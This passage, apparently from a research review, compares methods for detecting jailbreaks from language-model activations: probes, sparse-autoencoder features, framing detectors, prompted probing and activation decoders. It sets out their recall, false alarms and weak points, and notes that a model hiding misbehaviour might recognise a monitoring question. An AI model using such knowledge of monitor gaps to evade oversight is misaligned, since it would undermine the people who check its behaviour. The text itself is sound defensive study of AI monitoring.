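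z_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−15}) / 16

They then give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z_t), with w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here y is the label for the exchange and ℓ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. If the averaged scores at three tokens are −4, 0 and 4, their weights are about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. Low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore add almost nothing to the loss, but a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets nearly all the weight. This suits a system where one alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

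The probe takes activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers (people who try to break a model's defences), excluding anyone whose attempts were in the training data. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Using fewer layers or removing either change to the training made the result worse. At the same refusal rate, the probe did better than a small separate language model trained as a classifier, and nearly as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

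An attack success rate of 1.4% doesn't imply 98.6% recall, because an attempt that got no harmful answer counts as a failure even if the probe didn't flag it. Cunningham and colleagues also count an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, which they say may understate how often attacks succeed. The 0.1% is an average over ordinary conversations. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers, so a biology student would probably trigger false alarms more often than the average user.

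These results look much better than the 41.6% recall that Tehabsim and colleagues measured for a linear probe on Llama-3, even though Tehabsim and colleagues allowed ten times as many false positives. But the tests differ in almost every respect. Tehabsim and colleagues scored only prompts, across many kinds of attack, whereas Anthropic's probe covers one subject area and can use every layer and the model's answer. The performance of linear probes therefore varies with the setup, and a feature-based detector that beats a weak probe may not beat a stronger one.

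In Anthropic's production system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. That figure includes any correct alarms, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the system and found one high-risk attack, defined as one that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

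This result comes from combining the probe with a separate classifier. On the red-teaming data, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The probe apparently detects something the classifiers miss, so averaging its score with a classifier's removes more errors than averaging the scores of two classifiers.

### What each method costs to run

A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it only has to take a weighted sum of them. For a model with L layers and d numbers per activation, a probe on all layers takes about 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations for 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A separate classifier with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. With 4 billion parameters, that is about 8 billion operations, or about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

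By the same rule, a decoder based on Llama-3.1-8B takes about 16 billion operations per token. Suppose it receives one activation for each token of a 100-token prompt, then a 30-token question, and generates a 20-token answer. Those 150 tokens take about 2.4 trillion operations. A probe on all 32 layers of Llama would need about 26 million for the same prompt, roughly 90,000 times fewer. Using the "Yes" and "No" logits instead of generating an answer saves only the last 20 tokens, because the decoder still has to process the activations and the question.

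An SAE encoder that maps 4,096 numbers onto about 131,000 features takes around 1.1 billion operations per token, 4,096 times as many as the all-layer probe but only about a fifteenth of what Llama itself uses. If each feature has its own threshold, the operator can avoid most of this computation by computing only the features that the alarm uses, which would take about 1.1 million operations for 134 features. This doesn't work with a TopK encoder, because it has to score every feature to find the strongest ones.

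A detector's compute use matters most when it has to process every prompt. If a probe forwarded 5.5% of prompts, as in Anthropic's system, running the decoder only on those would reduce its average compute to about 130 billion operations per prompt.

### SAEGuardBench

*Gemma Scope* (2024), released with a large public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, listed detecting or fixing jailbreaks as an open problem and called for comparisons with fair baselines. Md A Rahman of Texas Tech University built the SAEGuardBench benchmark to make this comparison. In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, he tested eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

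Probes on raw activations outperformed probes on SAE features on every model. The AUROCs were 0.949 and 0.712 respectively on Gemma-2-2B, 0.922 and 0.709 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.867 and 0.477 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.000 and 0.949 on Llama-3.3-70B. The gap persisted when Rahman used other layers, wider SAEs or nonlinear classifiers.

He attributes it to the SAE's training objective, which rewards good reconstruction. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE can leave out a low-variance direction with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 in a direction that tracks the topic. In another direction, harmless prompts average −0.5 and harmful ones +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The total variance in that second direction is only 0.29, so an SAE that left it out could still explain 99.7% of the variance.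 But the two groups' averages are five standard deviations apart, so a probe could separate them almost perfectly.

Rahman looked for this pattern in the directions that carry the safety signal. One of the main directions accounts for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction, but 58% in the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. This fits his explanation, as does a result from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Neither result shows that the loss of this direction *causes* the poor detection. A more direct test would train one probe on the reconstruction and another on the residual, then compare how well they detect jailbreaks.

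A second cause may be overfitting. Rahman also gave classifiers the raw activations and the SAE features together, and they recovered between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance. The combined input contains all the raw activations, so where performance fell below 100%, the classifier must have had trouble using it. Thousands of extra inputs make it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data, and a classifier that uses SAE features alone has the same problem.

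The score of 0.477 is worse than guessing, and the project page doesn't explain why. It might just be noise, since a useless detector's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. The classifier may also have learned a pattern that was reversed in the test data, for instance if role-play was common among the jailbreaks in one dataset and among the harmless prompts in the other. Or there may have been a mismatch between the SAE and the activations.

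Even a score of 0.5 would be surprising, because other researchers have found that SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B carry information about jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues used such features to mitigate attacks, and across four models, including this one, and thirteen attacks, their method balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that change the raw activations. The Llama-3.1-8B result therefore deserves less weight than the other three.

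The perfect score on Llama-3.3-70B suggests that the test was easy. A probe can reach 1.000 if the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts come from collections that differ in length, format or style.

SAEGuardBench is a preprint by a single author, but its main finding agrees with broader work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs didn't seem to help probes, even with few training examples or many wrong labels, where cleaner features might be expected to help. But *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports macro-F1 scores above 0.8 for SAE features on safety-related classification tasks, better than its baselines built on the model's hidden states. The way features are pooled over tokens may explain part of this disagreement.

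### Scores for logical rules over features

Aswal and Hudelot tested the original version of their guardrail on 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and 250 harmless questions that GPT-4.1 wrote. The same-token rule, their best, caught 78.8% of the harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of the harmless ones. Counting firings over the whole prompt was worse. One version caught 82.8% but blocked 41.2% of the harmless prompts, and another caught 70.0% and blocked 23.6%.

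Llama Guard 3, a small language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, caught 39.2% without blocking any harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-1B's own refusals caught fewer and blocked 1.6% of the harmless prompts. The rule has higher recall but also far more false alarms, so its recall alone doesn't make it a better detector. However, randomly blocking 21.6% of the prompts that Llama Guard lets through would raise its false positive rate to 21.6% and its recall to only about 52%. The features therefore add information on these prompts.

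The rules are still far from usable as a filter. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in 275 flagged prompts would be harmful. Aswal and Hudelot searched over many thresholds and reported the best setting for each rule, apparently on the same 500 prompts, so results on new prompts would probably be somewhat worse. They didn't compare their rules with a linear probe on the same activations, so we can't tell from the scores whether the features were worth extracting.

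### Features that go with successful attacks

Successful jailbreaks might activate a distinctive set of features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts and had another language model judge whether each one worked. They then examined the layer 19 SAE features at the last token of each prompt. Of the 65,536 features, they picked the 100 most strongly correlated with success. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these on average, and failed ones activated 5.3.

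Some of this gap comes from how they chose the features. If they used the same prompts to choose the features and compute the averages, even features with no real connection to success would show a gap, because the top 100 out of 65,536 would include many that matched by luck. A rough calculation puts the gap from luck alone at about 1.7 features. The observed gap is 4.9, so luck is unlikely to account for most of it.

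How well a detector would work depends on how much the counts of active features vary within each group, as well as on the two averages. If the features were active independently, an alarm based on the number of active features would have an AUROC of about 0.89. But features tend to be active together, which makes the counts vary more. With a standard deviation of 6 in each group, the AUROC would be about 0.72.

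Suresh and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones and left out harmless prompts, stating that they did not aim to separate harmless from adversarial prompts. They argue that successful jailbreaks are unusual inputs, which cause the model to activate extra features that have little to do with the text. But typos also increase the number of active features, by nearly 30% in a small model trained on children's stories when every word had a typo, and by some amount in Llama. An alarm that counted *all* active features could therefore flag a harmless message with many typos. The 100 selected features might be more specific to jailbreaks, but this would have to be tested on harmless prompts.

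The experiment's main success was in mitigation. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved towards their average on failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 46% to 7%, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests. For comparison, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that checks a prompt's text, flagged 48.3% of the jailbreaks. The attacks were therefore hard for that classifier to recognise from their text, but the comparison doesn't show that a detector built on features would have caught more of them.

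### Separating the request from its framing

SAE features are one way to split an activation into parts. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) splits it into two, one for a prompt's goal and one for its framing. In the dream example, the goal is to learn how to build a bomb and the framing is the dream.

The method uses 6,269 prompts, most of them written by GPT-4.1. Many pairs of prompts share a goal but differ in framing, or share a framing but differ in goal. A small network converts each activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. Training moves the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing closer together and pushes others apart, and does the same with goal vectors for prompts with the same goal. It also penalises overlap between the two vectors and requires that the original activation can be rebuilt from them.

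The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It measures how unusual this vector is compared with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags any prompt beyond the 95th percentile. If other harmless prompts resemble the reference set, about 5% of them will trigger it. FrameShield is designed to detect a jailbreak's framing, so it might also flag a harmless request that uses the same framing.

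The two vectors are only partly separate. On Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. An alarm on that model may therefore depend on the subject of a request almost as much as on the way the user presents it.

FrameShield's accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.94 across eight models when Farzam and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, scored between 0.59 and 0.75. Farzam and colleagues don't include a linear probe in their main comparisons.

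It is also uncertain what some of the scores measure. Farzam and colleagues describe the main test as a comparison on harmful prompts. If every prompt were harmful, a detector with accuracy a would have

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

which is never lower than a. But on Llama-3-8B, FrameShield's better version had an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.79, so the test must have included harmless prompts. In a second test, the scores for Llama Guard and for another method, GradSafe, fit this formula almost exactly, while FrameShield's don't. FrameShield scored 0.96 there on Llama-3-8B and Llama Guard scored 0.60, but the two figures may not come from the same mix of prompts.

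### Asking the model a question, then probing it

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared several detectors on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. None of the tasks was jailbreak detection, although violent and harassing content is among the things people use jailbreaks to get.

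With enough training data, SAE probes generally did better than a probe on the raw activations. Tillman and Mossing pooled each feature by taking its maximum over all tokens. This worked much better than using the features at the last token, except on film reviews, where the last token seems to hold most of the signal. Pooling the raw activations the same way made detection worse, which makes sense because a single raw entry, unlike a "violence" feature, has no clear meaning of its own.

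The raw probe used only the last token, so some of the SAE's advantage may come from covering the whole text rather than from the features themselves. Tillman and Mossing didn't compare their SAE probes with anything like Anthropic's probe, which also covers the whole text, by averaging raw scores as the text goes on, and uses every layer. Their SAE was also unusually large, with about 512,000 features, and was initially trained on 136 billion tokens, so a typical public SAE might do worse.

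Tillman and Mossing also tested a method that needs no SAE. They put the text in a new prompt, followed by a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the model's activation at the end of that prompt. They used the probe's score instead of the model's own answer. This "prompted probing" needed the least training data of all the methods and matched SAE probes when data was plentiful. Adding SAE features to it helped little. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question causes the model to gather what it has represented about the topic in one place, and that taking the maximum of each SAE feature achieves something similar.

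Asking the model a yes-or-no question and measuring the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits was a good baseline that required no training examples. Given enough examples, probes could do better, and they did much better at recognising false answers to factual questions. The activations after a question can therefore contain information that is missing from the model's answer.

In the decoder experiments, Huang and colleagues graded Llama's answers about its own thinking but didn't train a probe on Llama's activations after the question. Such a probe might detect a jailbreak even when Llama's answer is a refusal or a continuation of the story, and it would be a harder baseline for a decoder to beat than those answers.

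Prompted probing requires the model to process the text a second time, which takes about 16 billion operations per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. The amount of computation is therefore closer to a decoder's than to an ordinary probe's. If the question comes after the text, the operator can reuse most of that computation for several questions. The new prompt also contains the jailbreak, which could interfere with how the model processes the question. Tillman and Mossing reduce this risk somewhat by presenting the conversation as a quoted passage, but they didn't test it against jailbreaks. They also warn that a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour might recognise the monitoring question and adapt to it. A probe that reuses the original activations doesn't give the model this cue.

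Tillman and Mossing mention an informal comparison in which a smaller language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded the best of these methods on harassment and violence. The moderation model had the advantage of a larger training set.

### The published results side by side

The rows below can't be ranked against each other, because the detectors look for different things and the researchers measured them differently.

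| Method | Model | Target | Result | Harmless prompts included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful exchanges about weapons of mass destruction | About 1.4% of attacks succeeded at a 0.1% refusal rate | Yes, real conversations used to set the threshold |
| Probe plus separate classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same | One high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts; 0.05% of traffic flagged | Yes, a month of real traffic |
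| Raw probe and SAE probe (*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*) | Four models, 2 to 70 billion parameters | Jailbreak prompts | AUROC 0.867–1.000 for raw activations, 0.477–0.949 for SAE features | Yes |
| Eight features on one token (Aswal and Hudelot) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Disguised harmful requests | 78.8% recall, 21.6% false positives | Yes, 250 generated questions |
| Features correlated with success (Suresh and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreaks that succeed | 10.2 features active, against 5.3 in failed attacks | No |
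| FrameShield, with the layer chosen for each model (Farzam and colleagues) | Eight models, 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | Unusual framing | Accuracy 0.74–0.94 | Yes, judging by the F1 scores |
| Prompted probe and SAE probe (Tillman and Mossing) | A version of GPT-4o | Harassment, violence, false answers, sentiment | Both generally beat a last-token raw probe on AUROC, given enough data | Yes, but no jailbreak test |

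## Can an alarm be traced to what caused it?

Suppose a decoder answers that the assistant is about to explain how to make an explosive device, and it turns out that the user works in a quarry and asked about blasting permits. The operator will want to know what in the activations produced that answer. A trace can offer three things:

- *dependence*: the output depends only on features in a list that a person can inspect;
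- *agreement*: the labels of those features fit the output;
- *control*: changing the features changes the output.

Dependence limits where the operator has to look, and agreement makes the list understandable. Control is the strongest evidence because it shows that a feature made a difference and wasn't just active at the time. But a method can provide control without agreement, so the strongest kind of trace doesn't always include the weaker ones.

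A feature helps explain the detector if removing it stops the alarm, and it helps explain the jailbreak if removing it stops the subject model from complying.

### What each method offers

Neither a LatentQA decoder nor an activation oracle has a built-in list of features that an operator can inspect, label or change, because each takes in the whole activation. An operator can alter the activation and ask again, but a different answer would show only that the decoder uses the activation, not which part of it affected the answer.

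Huang and colleagues call a PCD's answers auditable because the decoder's only information about the activations is the list of active features. However, the list doesn't show which features the decoder used, and if the operator removes the bottleneck, the answers may also depend on information that isn't in the list.

An alarm can be traced to specific features most exactly when it comes from a linear classifier on SAE features, such as the guardrail in *ConceptGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025). The score is a weighted sum, so feature f contributes exactly w_f z_f, and setting the feature to zero removes exactly that amount. An operator can therefore calculate whether the alarm would have fired without that feature. *NExT-Guard* also uses its risk-related features to identify the unsafe tokens, so an operator can read those words without having to trust a label.

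Showing that a feature controls the subject model requires an experiment. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes one on features that a language model had classified as safety-related from their Neuronpedia labels. Multiplying the strengths of these features by 2.5 made the subject model's answers to harmful prompts up to 32% less toxic, and weakening the features made the answers more toxic. Because opposite changes had opposite effects, general damage to the model is a less likely explanation than it would be if toxicity had only dropped. These features have both agreement and control, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would make a good alarm.

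### Fifty refusals and a legal feature

Huang and colleagues tried to establish agreement for a PCD in two cases. In one, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak wrapper. Llama refused, usually citing the user's safety. The researchers then asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder gave legal liability as the reason for the refusal about half the time.

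Huang and colleagues checked this surprising answer against the list of features. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active features had a label that mentioned legal or formal contexts. The labels came from an earlier, separate process that didn't use the decoder's answers, so the researchers consider the agreement independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's representations. On one prompt they show in detail, the most active features also include some related to compliance and liability.

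The label is very broad, though, covering tokens such as full stops, legal or formal contexts, circumstances of responsibility, and references to future events. A feature with this label could be active because a request ends in a full stop or is worded formally. To find out, one could run the encoder on harmless requests with the same punctuation and style. If the feature were also active on "Give me instructions to bake bread.", it would do little to explain why Llama refuses to help build a bomb.

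A feature that is active in nearly every case also can't explain why only half the answers mention liability. Suppose each prompt gets one answer and 25 of the 50 answers mention it. Even if neither of the two prompts without the feature got a liability answer, only 25 of the 48 prompts with the feature did, so knowing that the feature is active would raise the chance of a liability answer from 50% to 52% at most.

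The feature could still matter in two ways. It might be stronger on the prompts where the decoder mentions liability. Or it might make a liability answer possible on all the prompts, with the decoder's random sampling determining which answers mention it. The bottleneck makes it easy to test whether the feature matters, by deleting it from the list, asking the same question again, and seeing whether liability answers become rarer.

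The way one looks for a matching label matters too. A ten-token request produces up to 160 entries. If one label in 100 mentioned the law and a prompt activated 100 different features at random, the chance of finding at least one legal label would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Finding the same feature on 48 prompts isn't a series of 48 separate coincidences either, because similar prompts tend to activate similar features.

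The question may also have shaped the answer. It gives two options, that the assistant is concerned for the user or for itself, and legal trouble is one of the more obvious reasons for an assistant to be concerned for itself.

Deleting the feature from the list would test only its effect on the decoder's answer. To find out whether liability affects Llama's refusals, researchers would have to change the feature inside Llama and see whether Llama refused less often. Even then, the result would be ambiguous, because a feature that responds to formal language might affect refusals for reasons unrelated to the law. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that directly tests why a refusal occurred.

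### Decimals that look like dates

Huang and colleagues' other case has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. They gave Llama a set of such comparisons and asked the decoder what non-numerical concepts the model was considering. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates, and features related to dates were among the most active in more than 90% of cases. Confusing the numbers with dates would explain the mistake, because 11 September comes after 9 September.

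Huang and colleagues could compare this with a 2024 intervention by Meng and colleagues, who corrected Llama's error by suppressing neurons related to dates. The earlier result makes it much more plausible that the decoder was describing something that affects Llama's answers.

But Meng and colleagues changed individual neurons inside Llama, whereas a PCD feature is a direction in the residual stream at layer 15. The two may represent the same thing, but suppressing the PCD's date features would be a more direct test. It would also help to know how often those features are active when Llama compares decimals correctly. If they were also active 90% of the time in those cases, their presence wouldn't explain the errors.

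The gap between 30% and 90% is a practical problem for an operator who asks only once, because most answers would leave out the dates even though the features were on the list. A person reading the list might notice those features, but would have to pick them out from everything else that was active. Huang and colleagues already knew what to look for, but the operator of a jailbreak monitor often won't.

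### Finding features whose labels fit

A feature's label can agree only loosely with the decoder's answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the system message indicated that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The decoder received only the activations on the user's message and had to identify the gender Llama was assuming. The features that Huang and colleagues list as relevant have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appears in the messages. Both are usually men's names, so the features could well represent something male, but an operator who took the labels literally would search the conversation for those names.

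The SAE's feature labels may be more useful to a person. Huang and colleagues compared the two dictionaries using directions for 58 known concepts, such as oceans and denim. For each concept, they took the 16 features in each dictionary whose directions were closest to the concept's, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the labels were relevant. Both dictionaries reliably produced at least one related feature, but the SAE produced more that were directly relevant.

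Some of the PCD's matches were good. For example, bags led to a feature for purses and handbags, and xylophones led to one for cowbells, which counted as related. Others were poor. Dogs led to a feature for a plural ending before words such as "Worms", and betrayal led to one for product features on web forums.

These results measure how well a dictionary matches a concept the researchers already know. They don't show how often the matching feature would be active in a real jailbreak, or whether the decoder would use it. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a subject model's activations.

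SAE labels also have limits. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that weak activations of a feature often don't seem interpretable, and that SAEs can distort features in odd ways. One example is feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. A "weapons" feature, for instance, might be inactive on the word "bomb" because the dictionary has a separate feature for bombs. An operator who looked only for "weapons" would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing a weapon. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can fix all these flaws, but they argue that an imperfect tool can still be worth having if it helps with a practical task.

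### What CC-Delta's features respond to

Assogba and colleagues chose CC-Delta's features without using the features' labels, then examined the top 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the words of the harmful request, all 25 were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak than when it appeared alone, and only six were active inside a jailbreak at all. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the request activates on its own, rather than by introducing new ones.

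Few of the labels are obviously related to harm. The top feature's label concerns freedom of speech and assembly, which could be relevant. Others concern musicians, health-conscious drinks, Java classes, circular shapes and a web framework. Neuronpedia had no activating examples for four of the 25. A second labelling method, which describes each feature as a text pattern, labelled one of them "any text". Assogba and colleagues noticed that many of the passages behind the musicians label mention danger or other sensitive subjects, but they call it "quite challenging" to explain behaviour through individual features.

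Assogba and colleagues were more confident about the features as a group. They suggested that the features were tied to the jailbreak mechanism and not to surface formatting, because the features also helped against attacks that weren't used to select them.

A reanalysis from August 2026 suggests that most of them respond to something very superficial. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how much of the preceding text a feature depends on. They take a token on which the feature is active and compute how much the feature's strength z would change if the embedding **x**_t of each token up to that point changed slightly:

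J_t = ‖∂z / ∂**x**_t‖²

Dividing by the total gives each token's share of the influence, p_t = J_t / Σ_u J_u. The feature's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

H is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens share it equally. In Gemma-2-2B, H was about 1 bit for a feature for the name "Robert" and about 5 bits for one for expressions of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues also compared features that depend on context with features that particular words can trigger. When they paired one of each at random, the context-dependent feature had the higher H 73% to 84% of the time.

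In a repeat of CC-Delta's selection, 21 of the 25 features had a nonlocality of 0. These features were active almost only on the first token of the bare request, where they have no earlier text to depend on.

This would explain why the features seem to weaken in a jailbreak. In the bare request "Tell me how to build a bomb", the word "Tell" comes first. In a role-play prompt, it comes after several sentences of story. CC-Delta compares the same words in both prompts, but not in the same position. A harmless request, such as one to bake bread, should therefore activate these features when it comes first and stop activating them when it comes after a story.

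Lin and colleagues then added different groups of features to the model's activations and measured how often the model resisted an attack that CC-Delta hadn't trained on. The attack presents the harmful request as the last item in a list of examples. The length in the table is the size of the change to the activation.

| Features or direction added | Length | Share of 404 attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
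| None | 0 | 0.511 |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 0.887 |
| The 21 positional features | 2.04 | 0.911 |
| The 4 other features | 2.40 | 0.504 |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 0.630 |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 0.775 |

The whole benefit came from the positional features, and the four that depend on the content had no measurable effect. Random directions also helped. One of length 3.19 achieved about 70% of the improvement from all 25 features, and one of length 2.04 achieved about 30% of the improvement from the positional features. Part of the protection therefore comes from disturbing the model's activations, whichever features are involved.

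Changing the positional features makes the model refuse more jailbreaks, but they don't seem to represent harm. Lin and colleagues give another example of this problem. If strengthening a feature makes a model go back and check its reasoning, the feature might represent uncertainty, or it might just make the model more likely to write "Wait".

These may not be the same features that Assogba and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues say they used the same model, but they name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, whereas Assogba and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original results do suggest that the finding carries over. On bare requests, 21 of the original 25 features have almost the same average strength, between 10.7 and 11.2. That would be odd for features that respond to subjects as different as musicians and Java classes, but it makes sense if they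 all respond to being at the start of a prompt. The matching count could be a coincidence, and checking directly where the original features are active would settle the question.

Such features would be little use to a monitor that tracks them over the whole prompt. In a jailbreak, the first word of the wrapper would presumably activate them instead, so they would be active once in almost every prompt, harmful or not.

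### Detecting with a probe and explaining with features

SAE features score poorly at detecting jailbreaks, so *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* proposes InterpGuard, a method that uses them only after a prompt has been flagged. A linear probe on the raw activations decides whether to flag the prompt. If it does, an SAE processes the prompt's activations, and the operator gets the Neuronpedia labels of the most active features. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets it wasn't trained on.

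For 98% of harmful samples, at least one of the ten most active features had a safety-related label. The project page gives no matching figure for harmless prompts, so it isn't clear how informative this is. If the figure for harmless prompts were 90%, for example, the labels would hardly distinguish the two groups. Checking ten features also makes a match fairly likely by chance. If 5% of all features had safety-related labels, a random draw of ten would include at least one of them 40% of the time.

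The most useful comparison would be with harmless prompts that the probe wrongly flags, because an operator has to tell these apart from real jailbreaks. Many of them probably mention dangerous subjects, so a safety-related label could make a false alarm look justified.

There is also a more basic problem, which is that the explanation may have little to do with the probe's decision. The probe never uses the SAE's features. Its score is s = **w** · **h** + b, and the SAE splits the activation **h** into a sum of feature directions **d**_f, a constant and a leftover part **e** that it fails to reconstruct. The score can therefore be written as

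s = Σ_f z_f (**w** · **d**_f) + **w** · **e** + c

where c collects the constants. A feature's contribution to the alarm depends on its strength z_f and on how well its direction lines up with the probe's weights. InterpGuard picks features by how active they are, so a very active feature can appear at the top of the explanation even if the probe ignores its direction.

For example, suppose "explosives" has a strength of 9 and **w** · **d**_f is 0.1, so it adds 0.9 to the score. "Role-play" has a strength of only 1, but **w** · **d**_f is 1.2, so it adds 1.2. The part of the activation that the SAE missed adds 2.4, and the constants are zero, so the total is 4.5. InterpGuard would list "explosives" first, although it accounts for only a fifth of the score and the part the SAE missed accounts for more than half.

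The leftover part could well be large in practice. Rahman attributes the SAE's poor detection scores to the SAE discarding directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If so, the features leave out much of the information the probe relies on. An operator can still learn from the labels what the model represents about a flagged prompt, but not why the probe flagged it.

An operator could get closer to such an account by ranking features by z_f (**w** · **d**_f) instead of z_f alone, and reporting how much of the score comes from **w** · **e**. This needs no new training, because the probe's weights and the SAE's directions are already available. The breakdown would be exact for that SAE, though another SAE could divide the same score differently. The operator would also still need to check every feature label.

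## Does a decoder read the model or guess from the prompt?

A jailbreak prompt usually contains the harmful request. A decoder that output "how to build a bomb" would seem to reveal the model's reasoning, even if it had only recovered the user's words from the activations, which is called text inversion. A decoder is also a language model, so it can use its own knowledge to guess an answer that isn't in the activations.

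Copying the prompt isn't a problem if the alarm is meant to spot harmful requests. But the operator already has the prompt, and a text classifier could check it directly. Activations are more useful when a request is hard to recognise as text, for example because the user has encoded it or scattered it over a long message. If the subject model has pieced the request together, its activations may represent the meaning more plainly than the prompt does.

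A decoder that recovers only the text of the request doesn't help an alarm predict whether an attack will succeed. Suppose Llama refuses a dream prompt, but a copy of Llama without safety training complies with it. The text is the same in both cases, so the decoder would give the same answer for both models.

This makes decoders hard to test. For a subject model M and a prompt x, the activations are

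**a** = f_M(x)

If the model M is fixed, the prompt x determines the activations **a**, so a decoder that knew enough about how M behaves could have inferred any correct answer from the prompt. To test whether the decoder reads the activations, researchers can compare it with a model that gets only the text, or keep the text the same and change something else.

### Answering without the activations

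Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), which first appeared in September 2025 and was revised in May 2026. By privileged information they mean information that one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They tested Patchscopes and a decoder trained on the LatentQA questions, using the six kinds of fact on which Pan and colleagues had reported strong results, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

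The baseline was the same language model, given the input text and the question as an ordinary prompt instead of activations. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the baseline and the trained decoder both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral-8B-Instruct, the baseline averaged 68%, the decoder 61% and Patchscopes 27%. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens, which put the baseline at a disadvantage because it tends to give long answers. The decoder still did better than the baseline on some facts, such as which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% on Llama).

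Pan and colleagues compared their decoder with probes and Patchscopes, which also work from activations. The decoder was better at extracting these facts from activations, but the results don't show that answering the questions required activations.

Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could account for the decoder's score. They trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct the input text from the layer 15 activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama along with the question. This two-step method also scored 64%, averaged over the six kinds of fact. So the activations contain enough of the text to explain the decoder's performance, although the result doesn't prove that the decoder works by recovering the text.

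A fairer test needs facts that the subject model knows and the decoder doesn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned base Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of people who don't exist, then gave the decoder the activations on a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". They made three versions of the biographies:

- In the plain version, the details fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
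- In the shuffled version, the same people have each other's details, so he might come from France and like skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names, countries, foods and sports are all invented.

The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time in the plain version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the fantasy version. It got none of the six attributes right in the fantasy version, although the subject model could recall most of these facts when prompted directly. When the decoder received activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones that model had learned, which suggests it was guessing from the names.

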